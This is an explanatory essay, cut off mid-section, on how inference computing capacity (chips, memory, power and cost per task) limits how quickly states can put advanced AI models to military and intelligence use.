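# Inference compute as a limit on how fast states can exploit advanced AI militarily

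## Running a model, and the argument that computing capacity limits military gains

A state can have access to an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model and still be unable to run it as much as its military and intelligence work requires. In 2026, for example, a shortage of suitable chips hampered American spy agencies' use of the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

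Much writing on AI and the balance of power concerns who gets a capability first. Two essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, examined how even a small early lead could give a country a decisive advantage. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, counts both among the widely cited works. A different view emphasizes how much computing a state can devote to a model once it exists. Pruet and colleagues consider it uncertain how a nation's computing for running AI affects its military advantage, and they list this among the uncertainties that matter most for international security.

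### Training, inference and tokens

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that applies them. Training is the computation that produces the model. A developer passes enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until its predictions improve. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or searching a program for flaws.

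Training a given model is largely a one-time expense, while every request adds an inference cost. A single training run takes far more computation than a single inference. But Sastry, Heim and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most AI computing already went to inference by early 2024, because so many people were using models at once. They cited an older estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 percent of its workload.

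A language model processes text as tokens, pieces equal to roughly three quarters of an English word. It takes in a request as a string of tokens, computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the string, and repeats. Since each new token needs another pass through the network, a longer output takes more computation.

The length of a model's answer is a poor guide to the compute used to produce it. In autumn 2024 OpenAI announced models that work through a problem at length before they respond, and Pruet and colleagues report an immediate jump in performance on many difficult problems. As an invented example, suppose an analyst receives a 600-word assessment, which is about 800 tokens. If the model made three attempts, each with 40,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, and then used 20,000 tokens to check the result, the assessment took about 140,000 tokens to produce. Compute per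 task means all the inference that goes into finishing one task, including reasoning, retries and checking.

### Chips, buildings and power

Large models run on accelerators, chips built for AI computation. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and AI researchers began using them around 2010 to 2012 because a neural network needs a vast number of simple multiplications, many of which a GPU can perform at the same time.

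A model's weights are a file, which anyone who holds it can copy at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues therefore class trained models, like data and algorithms, as non-rivalrous goods, because one person's use takes nothing away from another's. Computing hardware is rivalrous, since an accelerator that is translating intercepted messages cannot use the same cycles to search for software flaws. Each running copy of a model, meaning one instance working on one task at a stated speed, needs capacity on physical chips, and a thousand copies need correspondingly more. Sastry and colleagues describe the computing that a deployment needs as essentially a product of the model's design and size and the number of instances in use.

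The chips sit in data centers, which need a great deal of electricity. The University of Georgia's *Data Centers* (2025) divides the demand between computing equipment (servers, storage and networking) and the systems that support it, including cooling, power conditioning and backup. Engineers measure the load in megawatts (millions of watts) or, for the largest sites, gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the American foreign-policy think tank FPRI, notes that each additional megawatt also requires investment in substations, high-voltage lines and cooling systems. It compares computation to the fuel supply of twentieth-century navies, which likewise depended on slow and exposed chains of extraction, refining and transport.

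A country's chip count alone is therefore a poor guide to what its armed forces can run. National capacity is all the AI computing located in a state or, by another definition, all the AI computing its firms control anywhere. Usable capacity is the part that a military or intelligence service can use for a given kind of work at a given time. Classified capacity is the part of usable capacity in facilities approved for secret or top-secret data.

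### The capability date and the exploitation date

The capability date is the date on which some model can first do a task, whatever the cost. The definition disregards cost because, as Pruet and colleagues note, many tasks that are impossible at low reasoning effort become achievable with enough computing. A demonstration may therefore show that a task is possible while using far more computation than anyone could devote to it every day.

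The exploitation date is when a state can run that capability at the scale its military work requires. Two states with access to the same model have the same capability date, but their exploitation dates can be years apart. A single state can also have several exploitation dates for one model, with an earlier date for a task it needs done ten times a month than for one it needs done a million times.

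The relation can be put in a line. Let *D* be the number of tasks a service needs done each month, *c*(*t*) the compute per task at time *t*, and *U*(*t*) the service's usable capacity per month. On the computing side, the exploitation date is the first date, on or after the capability date, at which

*U*(*t*) ≥ *D* × *c*(*t*).

In a hypothetical example, a service wants to examine 10,000 programs for flaws every month, and each examination initially takes 50 accelerator-hours (one accelerator running for 50 hours). The service therefore needs 500,000 accelerator-hours a month. If it has 100 accelerators running around the clock, they provide 72,000 accelerator-hours in a 30-day month, enough for 1,440 programs, or about one in seven. If the compute per task halved every six months while the number of chips stayed the same, the service could examine all 10,000 programs a month after about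 17 months. If it also doubled its chips at the end of the first year, it could do so then. The calculation holds *D* fixed, but a service might find more programs worth examining as each examination required less compute.

The service in the example benefits from the first day. It can examine 1,440 programs, and it would presumably start with the most important ones. How much it loses by waiting depends on how the value is spread over the list. If a few hundred programs hold nearly all of it, the service loses little from a long gap between the two dates. If the value is spread evenly, or if nobody can tell in advance which programs contain the important flaws, the service loses about six sevenths of the benefit in the first month.

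### The four premises

The argument that computing capacity limits the pace of military gains applies to work done in data centers: analyzing intelligence, finding and using software flaws, designing equipment, and planning. It does not apply to every military use of AI. A small model that steers a drone runs on the drone, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that specialized military applications may need little computing. For work done in data centers, the argument has four premises.

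1. Military value rises with the amount of inference a state spends.
2. When the capability arrives, useful military demand for inference exceeds usable capacity.
3. The state cannot enlarge or reassign its capacity quickly, and running costs do not fall fast enough to close the gap at once.
4. No other input binds earlier.

If all four hold, the allocation of computing capacity sets the pace of military gains, and the capability date is only the earliest date the gains could begin. Allocation here means how capacity is split between civilian and military users, among agencies, and between training the next model and running the current one.

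A military service can benefit from extra inference in two ways. It can run more copies of a model to read more intercepts or test more designs, and the benefit then grows roughly in proportion to the computing used, for as long as there is unread material worth reading. It can also use more computation on each problem. OpenAI, in comments to the US government on a planned AI action plan, said that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase brings the same gain, so going from 100 units of computing to 1,000 adds as much as going from 10 to 100, but requires 900 additional units instead of 90.

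A small difference in intelligence, in that sense, might produce a large difference in military value. Pruet and colleagues give planning as an example. They define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably work out, given real limits on time and computing. Some operations contain traps, moves that look attractive unless the planner looks far enough ahead. If a trap becomes visible only at the twelfth decision, extending the horizon from eight decisions to eleven changes nothing, but extending it to twelve lets the planner avoid the trap or set it for someone else. The military benefit of more computing would then come in jumps. If instead the value of military work levelled off after a modest amount of inference, additional chips would add little and their allocation would hardly matter.

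In the premise about demand, "useful" limits the count to output that somebody would act on, because an intelligence service can always find more text to put through a model. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the AI chips in the United States could in a single day produce several times the text of all the books ever written, even with the most sophisticated reasoning models of early 2026. They add that either the models were not yet capable enough, or nobody had yet found the right methods, for output on that scale to change the foundations of a nation's power. They also propose a measure, National Inference Compute, for the sustained rate at which a country can deliver tokens of a given quality. The premise compares demand with usable capacity, so a particular service could face a shortage even if the national figure is high. If usable capacity already covers demand on the day the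 capability arrives, computing causes no delay.

The third premise is that new computing capacity and more efficient models will together arrive too slowly to prevent a militarily significant delay. A state can add capacity by building new data centers or taking over existing ones. *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands*, an assessment of 31 candidate locations by the American research institute RAND, found that nearly every government site lacked the generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale data center, and that at this scale the energy infrastructure would cost about as much as the data center itself. For taking over existing computing, Pruet and colleagues suggest a second measure, Compute Mobilization Latency, which is the time between a policy decision to use computing for a national purpose and the capacity coming online. Engineers also keep finding ways to run models with less computing.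 They can prune a network by removing weights that contribute little, or distill it by training a smaller model to imitate it. The premise allows for progress in both capacity and efficiency, as long as the remaining delay is long enough to matter militarily. A delay of three weeks would matter much less than one of three years.

The last premise depends on the idea of a binding constraint, which is the input that currently limits output. Adding more of it raises output, while adding more of the other inputs does not. Suppose a bakery has one oven that bakes 40 loaves an hour, bakers who can shape 100 loaves an hour, and flour for 200. The oven is the binding constraint, because the bakery would still produce only 40 loaves an hour if it hired another baker or ordered more flour. A second oven raises output to 80. A third brings oven capacity to 120 but raises output only to 100, because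 the bakers are now the constraint. RAND uses the term this way when it calls energy a binding constraint on data centers on federal land, where acreage alone does not make a site usable.

Besides computing, a military organization's inputs include data, trained staff, commanders willing to act on a model's output, and the means to do so. Computing is the limit if another thousand accelerators would produce better intelligence or more working designs this month and another hundred analysts would not. As in the bakery, the limiting input can change as the quantities change. A service might be short of chips in the first year and short of people to check the results in the second. The allocation of computing would then explain the pace of its gains for only part of the period.

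### Where different people place the limit

Lehane (2026), the chief global affairs officer of OpenAI, which sells advanced AI models, argued in a letter to congressional leaders that the government needs a dedicated supply of "strategic compute" because models improve within months while new computing takes much longer to field. Ma (2026) reports in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* that David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, warned that a shortfall in data storage and computing capacity could be catastrophic. Deptula was referring to computing for training AI on military data, not specifically to inference.

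The limit could also be outside the data center, in the factories that must build what AI helps design or the organizations that must use its output. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared an unprepared force to a person with a wired jaw at a feast.

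## How many copies a data center can run

The number of copies of a model that a data center can run depends on how fast each copy runs, how much text it handles at once and how many hours it works, so a count of copies means little unless it specifies all three. The same chips can serve many slow copies or fewer fast ones. A copy answering a short question uses less capacity than one that must keep a long case file in context, and a copy that works only in office hours leaves its share of the chips free at night.

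A convenient standard is a copy that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock. Customers of commercial models get roughly that speed. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 30 to 35 tokens a second, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60. The standard copy writes 180,000 tokens an hour, or about 135,000 words, though much of that may be intermediate reasoning that nobody reads.

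### From chips to copies

Dividing what the chips produce by what each copy uses gives the number of copies:

copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy.

A chip's output depends on how fast it calculates and how much calculation each token takes. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. Engineers call these the active parameters. Each one accounts for one multiplication and one addition, so a model performs about two operations per active parameter for every token it processes. It also performs some operations that relate each token to the text before it, and these increase with the length of the text. Leaving them aside,

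tokens per second per chip = operations per second × utilization ÷ (2 × active parameters).

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful calculation. It is usually far below 100 percent because a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes 5 to 30 percent for inference.

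### An illustration

This example uses round numbers and does not describe an actual site. Suppose a model has 49 billion active parameters, as the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro does according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a hardware study from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The model would need about 10^11 (100 billion) operations per token. A chip capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 20 percent utilization, would generate about 2,000 tokens a second, enough for 40 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

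If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, a 100-megawatt site holds about 71,000 chips and can run about 2.9 million copies.

The power figure used here slightly overstates the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. That is about 1.6 kilowatts for each H100, an older chip with about the speed assumed here. At that rate, the site would run 2.5 million copies instead of 2.9 million.

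Model size matters much more, but developers of the leading closed models rarely publish it. Epoch AI could only estimate that GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters. The same site would run about 290,000 copies of a model with 490 billion active parameters, ten times as many as the first model. If long texts also cut the chips' output to a fifth, it would run about 57,000.

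Copies on the illustrative 100-megawatt site, by speed:

| Model and use | 25 tokens a second | 50 tokens a second | 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion active parameters | 5.7 million | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |
| 490 billion active parameters | 570,000 | 290,000 | 140,000 |
| 490 billion, with a fivefold loss to long texts | 114,000 | 57,000 | 29,000 |

The highest count is 200 times the lowest, with the same chips and power. The table also oversimplifies speed, because doubling the speed of each copy can cut the number of copies by more than half.

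### Why memory often runs out first

The formula describes a chip that is busy calculating, but often the chip is waiting for data from memory. It has to fetch a weight before applying it, and fetching can take longer than the multiplication.

Calculation speed sets the limit when a model reads a request, because the model processes many tokens at once and uses each weight it fetches for thousands of them. When the model writes, it produces one token at a time and has to fetch the weights again for each one, so the limit is how fast the chips can read them from memory. Epoch AI analyzed Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips. The weights occupy 500 gigabytes and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so a full pass over the weights takes almost a thousandth of a second.

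Operators serve many users together, since a single pass over the weights can produce the next token for all of them, but each user's output slows as more are added. In Epoch AI's simplified model, where each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a rack with 870 users gives each about 770 tokens a second. Cutting the number to 200 raises the speed to only about 1,030, so the operator gives up more than three quarters of the copies to make the rest a third faster. Above about 870 users, the chips have no spare computing capacity, and doubling the number of users halves the speed of each. These speeds are theoretical, and Epoch AI found that its model overestimated the results of real tests by a factor of five on average. A military user who needs fast answers, for instance during a cyber intrusion, would still face the same kind of trade-off between speed and the number of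 copies.

Long texts add work for the chips that cannot be spread across users in this way. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so that it does not have to recalculate them. The cache grows in proportion to the context, which is the text the model has in view. For Kimi K2.6, 8,000 tokens of context take up about 280 megabytes. At 128,000 tokens, the cache would be about 4.5 gigabytes for each copy, and the chips must read all of it every time that copy writes another token.

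Contexts of that length are normal for agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. Each step adds its results to the context. Quilici and colleagues recorded their own firm's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and replayed those sessions on different chips. In their tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request contained 88,000 tokens of input and produced 413 tokens of output. One request in ten had more than 272,000 tokens of input.

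Most of that input repeats what the model read in the previous step, so a system with enough memory can take it from the cache. The number of agents a server can run then depends on how much cache fits in its memory. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 agents at once on a server with NVIDIA's B300 chips, whose fast memory could hold the caches for about 43 million tokens, or 112,000 per agent. The B200 has two thirds as much memory, but its server had room for only 22 million tokens, and with 196 agents it already had to move much of the caches to slower memory. The model's weights take up the same space on either server, so almost all the additional memory on the B300 is available for agents.

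The fivefold loss in the illustration is an assumption, and Epoch AI's results suggest that long inputs could make the loss as large as 40-fold. Epoch AI estimated that all the NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. The figure fell to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million with 128,000, a 40-fold drop overall. A loss that large would leave the illustrative site with about 7,000 copies of the larger model. But Epoch AI treated every request as new, so the chips had to process all 128,000 tokens each time. An agent that reuses its cache avoids most of that work, so five is a more plausible figure than 40 for agents. The loss would still be greater for a service that gives its copies a stream of new documents than for one whose copies return to the same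 file.

### What tests on real hardware found

The illustration also counts only the tokens that a copy writes. Epoch AI's adjusted estimate for a GB200 rack is about 400,000 output tokens a second, or 5,600 per chip. The formula gives about 31,000 for the same chip and model at 20 percent utilization. Epoch AI's figure is lower because the rack also reads eight tokens for every one it writes, and each token read needs its own calculation. Each chip processes about 50,000 tokens a second when both are counted, which implies a utilization of around 32 percent. The formula therefore gives a reasonable figure for total tokens processed but overstates the number written. If each copy in the illustration read eight new tokens for every one it wrote, the number of copies would fall from 2.9 million to about 320,000.

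A more direct check is to count agents on real machines. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, describes a test that replayed recorded programming sessions and added agents until the system became too slow. The sessions' contexts averaged about 27,000 tokens. NVIDIA reports that each GB300 chip supported 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro at the slowest permitted speed, while each H200, from the previous generation, supported 1.4. NVIDIA gives that speed as 30 tokens a second, but Artificial Analysis gives it as 20.

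The H200 calculates at least as fast as the chip in the illustration, for which the formula gave 40 copies of a model of the same size. Memory explains much of the difference. Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 could serve this model to a few users at a time but lacked the fast memory to serve many. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system for the test. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and cautioned that better settings might improve the H200's result.

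NVIDIA gives figures of 61,400 agents per megawatt on the GB300 and 2,600 on the H200, counting only the power that the accelerators draw. If half of a 100-megawatt site's power reached the accelerators, the site would support about 3.1 million agents on the newer chips and 130,000 on the older ones. The illustration's 2.9 million is close to the first figure, but this is partly a coincidence because the illustration assumes a slower chip and a faster copy. The agents in the test also don't write all the time. They spend some of it reading and waiting for tools, with a median delay of one second per call.

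A state that owns 10,000 accelerators could thus run 14,000 agents or 575,000, depending on which chips it bought. Replacing old chips can matter as much as adding new ones. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. NVIDIA claims in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that its next system, Vera Rubin, produces up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300, also on DeepSeek V4 Pro, though SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result.

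### A check by price

Prices allow a rough check without knowing a model's size or the chips it runs on. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a list price of $20 per million output tokens. A copy writing 50 tokens a second all year would produce about 1.58 billion tokens, at a cost of about $31,500. The $9 billion that the White House approved for spy agencies to catch up on AI would pay for about 285,000 copies for a year.

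That leaves out the input, which can cost more than the output. Epoch AI calculated that the $300 a day some Apple engineers may spend on AI would buy about 5 million output tokens at the prices of Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model. The calculation assumes 25 tokens of input for each token of output, with most of the input at the lower price for cached text. On those assumptions, the full cost is $60 per million output tokens, or about $95,000 a year for a copy writing continuously, so $9 billion would pay for about 95,000 copies. Kimi K2.6, a smaller model, costs $4 per million output tokens, so the same money would buy 1.4 million copies, not counting input.

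According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle site cost $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, so a 100-megawatt site would cost about $3.2 billion at the same rate. Over an assumed working life of four years, that comes to about $800 million a year for hardware and buildings, excluding electricity and staff. Each copy would then cost less than $300 a year if the site ran 2.9 million of them, about $2,800 if it ran 290,000, and about $14,000 if it ran 57,000.

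The list price of $31,500 fits best with the lowest count, especially if about half of it is margin, as Epoch AI guesses is the case for OpenAI. This is weak evidence for the low count, because Anthropic may charge more when demand exceeds supply. Still, a planner running the leading models on long files would be safer assuming tens of thousands of copies per 100 megawatts of H100-class chips than millions.

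Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. This is about half of the illustration's 57,000, although Anthropic can use a site eleven times as large as the illustration's. The figure doesn't show how many agents Anthropic could run, because the company also needs computing to train models and serve customers, and its employees may not have had work for more agents. One agent may also amount to several copies, since it can start subordinate agents that work at the same time.

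### Why published counts differ so widely

Published estimates range from about 100,000 copies to hundreds of millions. Much of the disagreement is over which unit to count. In its study of OpenAI, Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day. It assumed OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for inference and checked the result against the number of messages ChatGPT sends. Its median estimate was about 19 trillion tokens a day. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second, that output corresponds to about 4.4 million copies.

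Epoch AI converted OpenAI's token output into human workers in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal the thinking of 80 million people. But a token of GPT-5's reasoning may be worth less than a token of human thought, so the second conversion is based on finished work. On software tasks set by METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI models, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. By that measure, OpenAI's output equals the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining the two conversions, Epoch AI estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

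An older method compares chips with the brain. If a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a rough and disputed figure, the same OpenAI chips match the computing power of only about 100,000 people's brains.

*Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the essay *AI 2027*, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. The forecast equates that speed with 500 words, or about 670 tokens, a second. The same total output would supply about 13 million copies running at 50 tokens a second. The estimate depends on large gains in model efficiency and a much larger stock of chips. It also depends on how the company divides its computing, with 35 percent expected to go to research experiments and 20 percent to generating training data. A company or government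 with other priorities could run many more copies, or fewer.

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected that the chips available when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives would be able to run "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents", and soon afterwards at more than ten times human speed. By AGI he meant a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Because he counted human-equivalents rather than copies, the estimate depends on a judgment about how much work each copy can do.

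The post *Counting AGIs* (cash and Taylor, 2024) compares several ways of making such estimates. All of them divide the available compute by the compute one AGI needs, but they derive these two quantities differently. One method is based on the human brain, another on the capabilities of chips, and a third on the ratio between the compute for a training run and the compute for a single token.

The training method tends to produce large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At 10^11 operations per token, that much computation would produce 5 × 10^15 tokens, enough to keep 3.2 million copies writing for a year. But in training, as in reading, the model processes long stretches of text at the same time, which keeps the chips busy. When the model writes, the same chips often wait for memory, so they would deliver fewer operations in a year than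 they did in training.

Counts of human equivalents obscure the quantities that matter most to a military planner. Tokens per second, for a named model at a stated context length, are easier to measure, and a military service can use them to estimate how much of its own work the model could do. But token counts do not measure how much of that work will be usable.

### Why a copy is not a worker

A copy can run for all 168 hours of a week, about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour job, but it does not always work faster than the person. At 50 tokens a second, GPT-5 would take between 33 minutes and five and a half hours to do the METR tasks that take a person an hour, not counting the time its tools take to run. One copy running for 24 hours would finish between 4 and 43 such tasks, while a person would finish 8 in a working day. This range applies only to software tasks and to one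 model from 2025, and a newer model can use more tokens per task when it takes on harder work.

The comparison holds only for work that the model can do at all. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real freelance projects, including architecture, data analysis and video. Human judges rated the work of the best system, Anthropic's Fable 5, at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8 percent of the projects. The best rate has risen quickly, from 2.5 percent when the test first appeared. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a trial of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Neither test involved intelligence or military planning.

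Running more copies does not reliably make up for a model's failures, because a model that lacks the skill for a project will usually fail again on the next attempt. If it instead succeeded by chance in one attempt out of six, and somebody could recognize the successes, six times as much computing would deliver nearly as many good results as a perfect model. Copies of the same model also share its blind spots, so a thousand of them are more likely to miss the same thing than a thousand analysts with different training.

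People also have to review the results. If 57,000 copies each finish four hour-long tasks a day, at the slow end of the range, they would deliver 228,000 results a day. If each result takes ten minutes to review, the service would need 4,750 reviewers working eight hours a day on nothing else. At the fast end it would need about 51,000. For some kinds of work a program can do most of the checking, for example by running an attack on a piece of software to see whether a reported flaw is real, but there is no such test for an assessment of what a foreign government intends to do.

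## Why a new capability is expensive to run at first, and how fast the cost falls

The compute a task needs depends on which model does it and how good the result has to be. A model often produces better work when it uses more inference compute, so the first success at a hard task tends to take a lot of it. Later models usually need less for the same task. How fast the compute needed falls determines how long a state with too few chips must wait before it can use a capability at scale.

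### How models turn computation into better results

A model can reason for longer before it answers, which takes more tokens. Ord (2025) finds this most useful for tasks that people solve by methodical reasoning or that take them a long time, and for tasks with an objective check, such as mathematics and programming. The research organization GovAI published this technical report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, without formal peer review. An operator can spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question, whereas using a larger model raises the cost of every request.

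A model can also try many times. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, *n* attempts produce at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model has a one-in-three chance of completing a task on each attempt, at least one of three attempts will succeed about 70 percent of the time. If the chance is one in a hundred, it takes 69 attempts to reach even odds. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of repeated attempts, because they assume that attempts are independent, while copies of the same model have the same weaknesses. Attempts can run in parallel, which takes more chips but no more time, whereas a single chain of reasoning can last many hours because each step depends on the one before.

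Checking which attempt succeeded can take more work than finding the answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known question in geometry, with an 18-page proof. A later project needed 1.2 million lines to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. Most of those lines derive a deep result that the 18-page version could simply cite.

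Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference on a task improves performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in the compute for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten. Developers have been raising the level at which this happens, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

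### Fewer tasks from the same chips

Ord's argument about copies starts from the chips that trained the model, which are free to run it once training ends. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that they could run millions of copies. But if the developer reached the new capability by using 100 times as much inference per task instead of by training a larger model, the same chips could do only 1 percent as many tasks. In the copy formula, a site that runs 57,000 copies at 50 tokens a second would still run 57,000, but each copy would take 100 times as long to finish each task.

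Ord concludes that the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do. Governments could then see the capability demonstrated, and researchers could study it, before it had much effect on the world. Stealing such a model would also be less rewarding, since the thief would still have to pay for the inference, though a thief with only a few tasks in mind could afford to spend heavily on each. A military service with one very important target and many minor ones could likewise spend heavily on the important one.

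Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disputes the idea that automated work is becoming unaffordable. It calculates that frontier models cost roughly 3 percent as much as a person for tasks at their 50 percent horizon (the length of task they complete half the time), and that this share has not risen as the models improved. Bills have grown because the tasks have grown longer. This is good evidence against a general forecast that AI labor will cost more than human labor. But an intelligence service can still run out of approved chips, even for work that would cost 3 percent of an analyst's salary.

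Ord also describes how the high cost could be brief. A developer could use heavy inference inside the laboratory to get better answers, train a new model to give those answers without the long reasoning, and repeat. Google DeepMind built its Go-playing system, AlphaGo Zero, in this way. The system searched ahead from each position, calling its model thousands of times, and then trained the model on the results. After 40 days, the model alone was rated 3,055, the level of a professional player, so that level of play no longer required the expensive search. Search still raised the rating to 5,185. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory do the same successfully with language models, and thought the process might stall early.

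### A test with a price on every attempt

Developers seldom publish what a first success cost them, but *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives unusually complete figures. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a catalog of Paul Erdős's problems. He chose the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, working alone, with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 or 72 hours.

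A then-unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. One solution cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16. At about $15 an hour, running an agent on such problems around the clock for a year would cost about $130,000. Two older OpenAI models and two from Anthropic solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try again, less systematically and often with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five problems:

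| Problem number | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. The successful attempts in the table cost about $4,600, or 2 percent of the total. Most of the money went to problems that Astra never solved, including 172 completed attempts on 56 of them. Counting all attempts, the five solutions cost $44,000 each, but someone who knew in advance which problems Astra would solve could have had all five for about $1,600.

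An intelligence service looking for flaws in unfamiliar software would also pay for failed attempts, so it must budget for more than the price of a successful one. Developers' announcements often leave out the failures. When OpenAI presented ten mathematical results from Astra, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had failed to solve or what those failures cost.

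The official run also shows, by accident, how much the testing budget affects when a capability is recorded. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the testing software calculated its spending using the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra actually cost about twice as much, and its failed attempts used between $545 and $572 each. The extra money allowed it to disprove problem 1, which dates from 1931, for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score because it exceeded the $300 limit. Astra therefore had this capability at a budget of $405 but not at $300. A state that spends little on testing models will tend to record capabilities later than one that spends freely.

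A better model can matter as much as a bigger budget. The four other models could also spend $300 per problem, but they solved none. Ord's scenario of fewer copies assumes that trained models stay near the level of GPT-5 or improve slowly, with most new capability coming from inference. The Erdős results fit a mixture of gains from training and inference, in which Astra's training made the problems solvable but solving them still required heavy inference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of those solutions came in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

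Mathematics suits heavy spending because Lean can check proofs automatically. Requiring proofs in Lean also raises the cost, since a model may find a correct argument and then use up its budget formalizing it.

### Why a token gets cheaper while a task gets dearer

In his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier contrasted two trends. Models do better the more an operator spends on running them, while the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls quickly. The cost of a task is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the price per token, and the number of tokens can rise while the price falls. Suppose a model does a task with 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, for 10 cents. A year later, a new model uses 200,000 tokens at $2 per million, for 40 cents. The task now costs four times as much, even though the price per token is a fifth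 of what it was. The second result may well be better, or may be one that the first model could not have produced at all.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of running models on standard tests by multiplying the tokens they used by the lowest available prices between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while running the leading models became 3- to 18-fold more expensive each year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. In an early demonstration on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting.

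Gundlach and colleagues also measured progress with spending held constant. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, scores then improved at about half the usual rate. A service with a fixed budget would have seen much slower progress than readers of the headlines would have expected, at least on that test. Holding spending constant slowed progress considerably less in mathematics and software engineering.

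Part of the rise may be hard to avoid. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, agrees that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces reasoning models, opens up new tasks largely by letting a model use longer outputs productively. Harder tasks often have more steps, and more training doesn't seem to reduce the number of tokens those steps take. The reply gives a more optimistic view than Ord's of the training itself, which has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

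### How fast the cost falls at a fixed standard

Estimates of the yearly fall run from less than twofold to several hundredfold, largely because they measure different things.

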